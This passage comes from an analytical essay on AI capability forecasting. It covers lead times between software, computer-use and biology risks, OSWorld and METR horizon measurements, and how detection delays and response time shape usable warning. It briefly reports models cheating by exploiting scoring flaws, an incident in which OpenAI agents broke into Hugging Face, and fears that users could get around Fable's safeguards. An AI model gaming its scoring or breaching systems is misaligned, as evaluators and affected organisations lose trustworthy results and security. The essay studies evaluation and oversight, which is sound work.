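A further assumption is that the same horizon is equally dangerous in both domains. If one domain becomes dangerous at a one-hour horizon and another at eight hours, the second will cross its threshold three doublings later, even if models are equally skilled at both. At four months per doubling, that is a year of lead time due entirely to where the thresholds were set.

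There is also very little data on skills that lag. Computer use was METR's only example of a domain with short horizons, and METR said it didn't know whether such domains would catch up or stagnate.

### Checking the forecast on OSWorld

OSWorld gives a model a Linux computer and a small job, such as adding page numbers to a document. People completed 72.4% of the tasks. The start-up AGI, Inc. reported in *The World's Most Capable Computer Agent* (2025) that its agent had reached 76.3% that October. Among general-purpose models, GPT-5.4 passed the human score with 75.0%, up from GPT-5.2's 47.3%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*. The Next Web (2026) dates that result to 5 March 2026. The 76.3% and 75.0% scores are the companies' own figures.

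So computer use reached the human score 7 or 12 months after the March 2025 data in METR's comparison, well short of two years. But the estimate in the lead-time table is for a different event, when computer use would reach a horizon of around 100 minutes. The median OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a harder successor from the same research group, has 108 tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. In a typical task, the model has to file an expense claim by finding receipts across several programs, and respond to an email that arrives while it is working. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks.

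METR's curve can convert the two-year gap into expected scores on both tests. If software had a horizon of about 100 minutes in March 2025, the horizon for computer use was 1 to 2.5 minutes. The table below projects that horizon forward at each pace and, for simplicity, treats every task as having the median length. For the original OSWorld, the median is 2.8 minutes after METR lengthens the human times to account for people's failures.

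| Test and date | Expected score, doubling every 4 months | Expected score, doubling every 89 days | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, October 2025 | 54% to 72% | 64% to 79% | 76% (AGI, Inc.'s agent) |
| OSWorld, March 2026 | 72% to 85% | 83% to 91% | 75% (GPT-5.4) |
| OSWorld 2.0, June 2026 | 15% to 29% | 29% to 48% | 21% (Claude Opus 4.8) |

The four-month pace fits general-purpose models fairly well, and the specialised agent was ahead of it. At that pace, computer use would reach the 100-minute horizon between December 2026 and June 2027. The ranges are wide, though, and a forecast of anywhere from 15% to 29% is easy to meet.

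Some of the agreement is also luck. If the curve were right, the models of June 2026 should have completed between a third and half of 30-minute tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 20% to 24% of tasks under 45 minutes, and no plotted model completed a task longer than 163 minutes. The time a task takes a human is a poor measure of the difficulties agents had with it. They handled individual clicks and commands well but lost track of instructions, missed new information and guessed when they should have asked.

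The original OSWorld also changed while models were improving on it. XLANG Lab, which maintains it, fixed more than 300 problems in the July 2025 update, after METR had taken its data. If an error had made a task impossible, fixing it would have looked like an improvement in the models.

Coding improved before computer use, but some of the computer-use progress it seemed to predict was itself progress in coding. Epoch AI found that models could complete about 15% of OSWorld tasks using only typed commands, and could replace much of the clicking with scripts in another 30%. Better coding therefore raises the computer-use score directly.

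### When the leading test runs out

A lead time can't be calculated once models reach the top of the scale in the leading domain. OSWorld is close to that point. By August 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% and the top agent 90.2%, according to the *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), the company Yutori's copy of the official results. Epoch AI had judged about 10% of the tasks to have serious errors, so there may be little left to measure except how models cope with faulty tasks.

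The software scale has a similar problem. In January 2026, METR enlarged its test suite from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. That interval spans 2.1 doublings, which adds about eight months of uncertainty to any lead time if the horizon doubles every four months.

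Changing the tasks also changed the estimates for existing models. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although the models themselves had not changed and both estimates used mostly the same ones. For a 40-fold gap, the old doubling time gives 29 months of warning and the new one gives 23.

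In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A model with a 20-hour horizon may therefore look much the same as one with a 100-hour horizon. That difference is more than two doublings, or about nine months of progress if horizons double every four months.

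Cheating makes the top of the scale even harder to interpret. METR searches for runs in which a model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, and human reviewers decide which runs to rescore. In an invented example, a model passes 20 of 30 attempts at long tasks but cheats in 8 of those 20. Its success rate is 67% if the cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure and 55% if evaluators drop those runs. That choice determines whether its 50% horizon is longer or shorter than these tasks. The highest figure may be the most relevant to an attacker who only wants a result, while the lowest better indicates whether a model can do the work without cheating.

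Even a test with plenty of room for higher scores has to be run on the right models. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate each model and doesn't promise to cover them all. When it last updated its tracker in May, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were still missing.

### Scores that move for other reasons

People who know that others are watching a score have reasons to change it. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Meta, which submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public leaderboard. That version differed substantially from the one Meta released.

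METR thinks real work is harder for models than benchmarks are, partly because benchmarks take few resources to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. This can make the estimated lead time too long or too short. If a developer trains heavily on the leading domain's test and quadruples that domain's measured horizon without improving anything else, the lead appears to grow by two doublings, or eight months. The lead appears to shrink by the same amount if the developer does this with the lagging domain's test.

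The incentive changes once a high score can force a company to delay a product. The company then has a reason to keep its model's score below the threshold, and it can do so without making the model less capable. It might choose a harder version of the test, give the model a smaller token budget or count refusals as failures.

Refusals already lower some newer models' scores on SecureBio's biology index. Suppose an older model answers every question and gets 65% right, while its successor refuses 30% of them and gets 80% of the rest right (invented figures). The successor scores 56%, which looks like a decline. If it would have done equally well on the questions it refused, it would have scored 80% without refusals, 15 points higher than the older model.

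This error is dangerous for a bellwether because it makes biology look further behind cyber than it is. Separately reporting accuracy on the questions a model answers helps, but it can also mislead, since the model might refuse mainly the hard ones. Testing a version without safeguards is better, but it requires the developer's cooperation.

Outsiders who test only publicly released models also start late. Anthropic gave selected companies and government agencies access to Mythos about two months before it publicly released Fable, a model from the same generation. Anyone relying on tests of public models would have lost those two months of warning, plus the time Mythos had spent inside Anthropic before that.

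### How late a test can be

How quickly evaluators notice that AI has crossed a danger threshold depends on how good their tests are and which levels of danger they test for. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a simple mathematical model of this. In the model, danger is a single number that rises as AI improves, and evaluators have tests for different levels of it. They estimate danger as the highest level at which any test has detected a capability. The model assumes that tests can miss a danger but never report one that isn't there.

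Each stretch of the scale has a *test sensitivity*, k, which is the rate at which tests there detect what a model can do. If k is constant and the model is x steps past the threshold, then

chance that evaluators have missed the crossing = e^(−k × x)

In Bova and colleagues' example, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and AI advances one step per period. They compare good tests with ones a quarter as sensitive, and their results match sensitivities of 2 and 0.5. They then suppose that evaluators lack the resources to build tests for severe dangers, so sensitivity drops to 0.1 from level 6 upwards.

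| Tests | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average delay if detected |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive throughout | Close to zero | 0.5 steps |
| Weak throughout | Just under 10% | 1.5 steps |
| Sensitive, with few tests above level 6 | About 10% | Just under 0.5 steps |
| Weak, with few tests above level 6 | About 40% | 1.27 steps |

The average delay leaves out crossings that evaluators never notice, which is the only reason it looks shorter in the last row than in the second. With weak tests and few severe ones, evaluators miss two crossings in five. An institution that judged its tests by how quickly they had detected past dangers would not see this problem, because its records would not include the dangers it missed.

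These numbers are illustrative. If a step took four months, the delays in the first two rows would be two months and six months. That difference is large relative to a lead of 16 to 27 months, and it comes entirely from how much somebody invested in tests.

Bova and colleagues recommend dividing investment between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. Putting nearly all the money into tests for dangers well past the threshold adds about one step to the delay and leaves evaluators with a poor idea of how close models are beforehand. The gaps in the last two rows appear when nearly all of it goes into tests for dangers that models are already reaching.

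This supports using a bellwether in one situation, when the other domain's own tests are slow. Cyber tests are quick and fairly sensitive, whereas biology still relies on a few slow laboratory trials. If biology's tests would detect a crossing six months late, a cyber signal one month before the crossing would give warning seven months earlier. The cyber signal adds less as biology's tests improve.

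The model assumes there are no false alarms, so it can't be used to decide how sensitive tests should be. It also measures danger on a single scale, so it can't represent a system that is dangerous at hacking but still harmless at biology.

Detection also doesn't guarantee a response. One barrier Bova and colleagues list is that people dismiss early warnings as false positives, especially near a deadline. OpenAI's staff received an alert but let the evaluation continue, and 13 days after the alert the company's agents broke into Hugging Face.

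### Harder tests and automatic triggers

There is a good case for building the hardest tests first. Passing an easy test shows little, so developers respond by making a slightly harder one. If models improve quickly, they could pass every existing test while decision-makers still consider the evidence too weak to justify delaying a product. A more convincing test might then take another year to build.

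Alternatively, evaluators, developers and governments could start by agreeing on a result, such as a certain uplift in a demanding laboratory trial, that would justify a very expensive precaution. Evaluators would then design that experiment before any model was likely to pass. The parties would still disagree about how realistic it was, but they would argue about it before anyone had a product waiting for release.

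Sarma and colleagues are wary of making such a result an automatic "trip wire". They point out that models have already passed professional examinations and saturated tests meant to last for years, and that no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. They think thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute their significance when models reach them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. They would instead use indicators to organise continuing assessment, with explicit triggers for reconsidering plans.

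Their history could equally support the opposite conclusion. Policy may have stayed the same because nobody had committed to changing it. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, worries that without advance plans, people will first discuss essential decisions during a crisis. He proposes a public registry where AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file these plans, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside.

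Mengesha recognises that badly set triggers also cause problems. False alarms damage a system's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed dangers let harm build up unnoticed.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if more disruptive responses require stronger evidence. A cyber score could automatically trigger a second test, an immediate biology evaluation or a meeting with named decision-makers. These steps disrupt little, so they are worth taking even when a signal raises the estimated chance of danger only from 20% to 27%. Halting a product or suspending training because of a signal from another domain requires much better evidence, and probably human judgement. A fixed deadline for that judgement would prevent people from using assessment to put off the decision.

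### The time left to respond

What matters to anyone who has to act is the time left after detection:

usable warning = lead time − detection delay − response time

The Mythos and Fable releases provide one documented example of a response. Defenders had about two months between Anthropic's limited release and the public one to find and repair exposed systems, but nobody has published how much time they needed. SecureBio considers the early access successful but improvised and dependent on one company's choice.

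The next step was much faster. After Fable's release, officials feared that users could get around its safeguards. The US Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to block access by foreign nationals, and Anthropic took the model offline worldwide. The department later lifted the restrictions. A developer can evidently withdraw a model very quickly, at least while it runs on computers the developer controls, but could not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

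Suppose a signal in one domain came 21 months before danger in another, and evaluators noticed it six months late. That would leave 15 months, much more than enough to give defenders two months of early access. At the 89-day pace, the lead could be 16 months, which would leave ten. Either would be plenty of time to restrict access to a model, but ten months is too short for another laboratory trial like Active Site's, which took over a year.

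Neither is enough for the slowest precautions, such as the safeguards for automated AI research that Clymer and colleagues expected to take more than two years. With a six-month detection delay, the signal would have to come at least 30 months ahead. The 100-fold gap between software and computer use gave only 27 months at the four-month pace. Developers would therefore have to start on those safeguards before the signal appeared.
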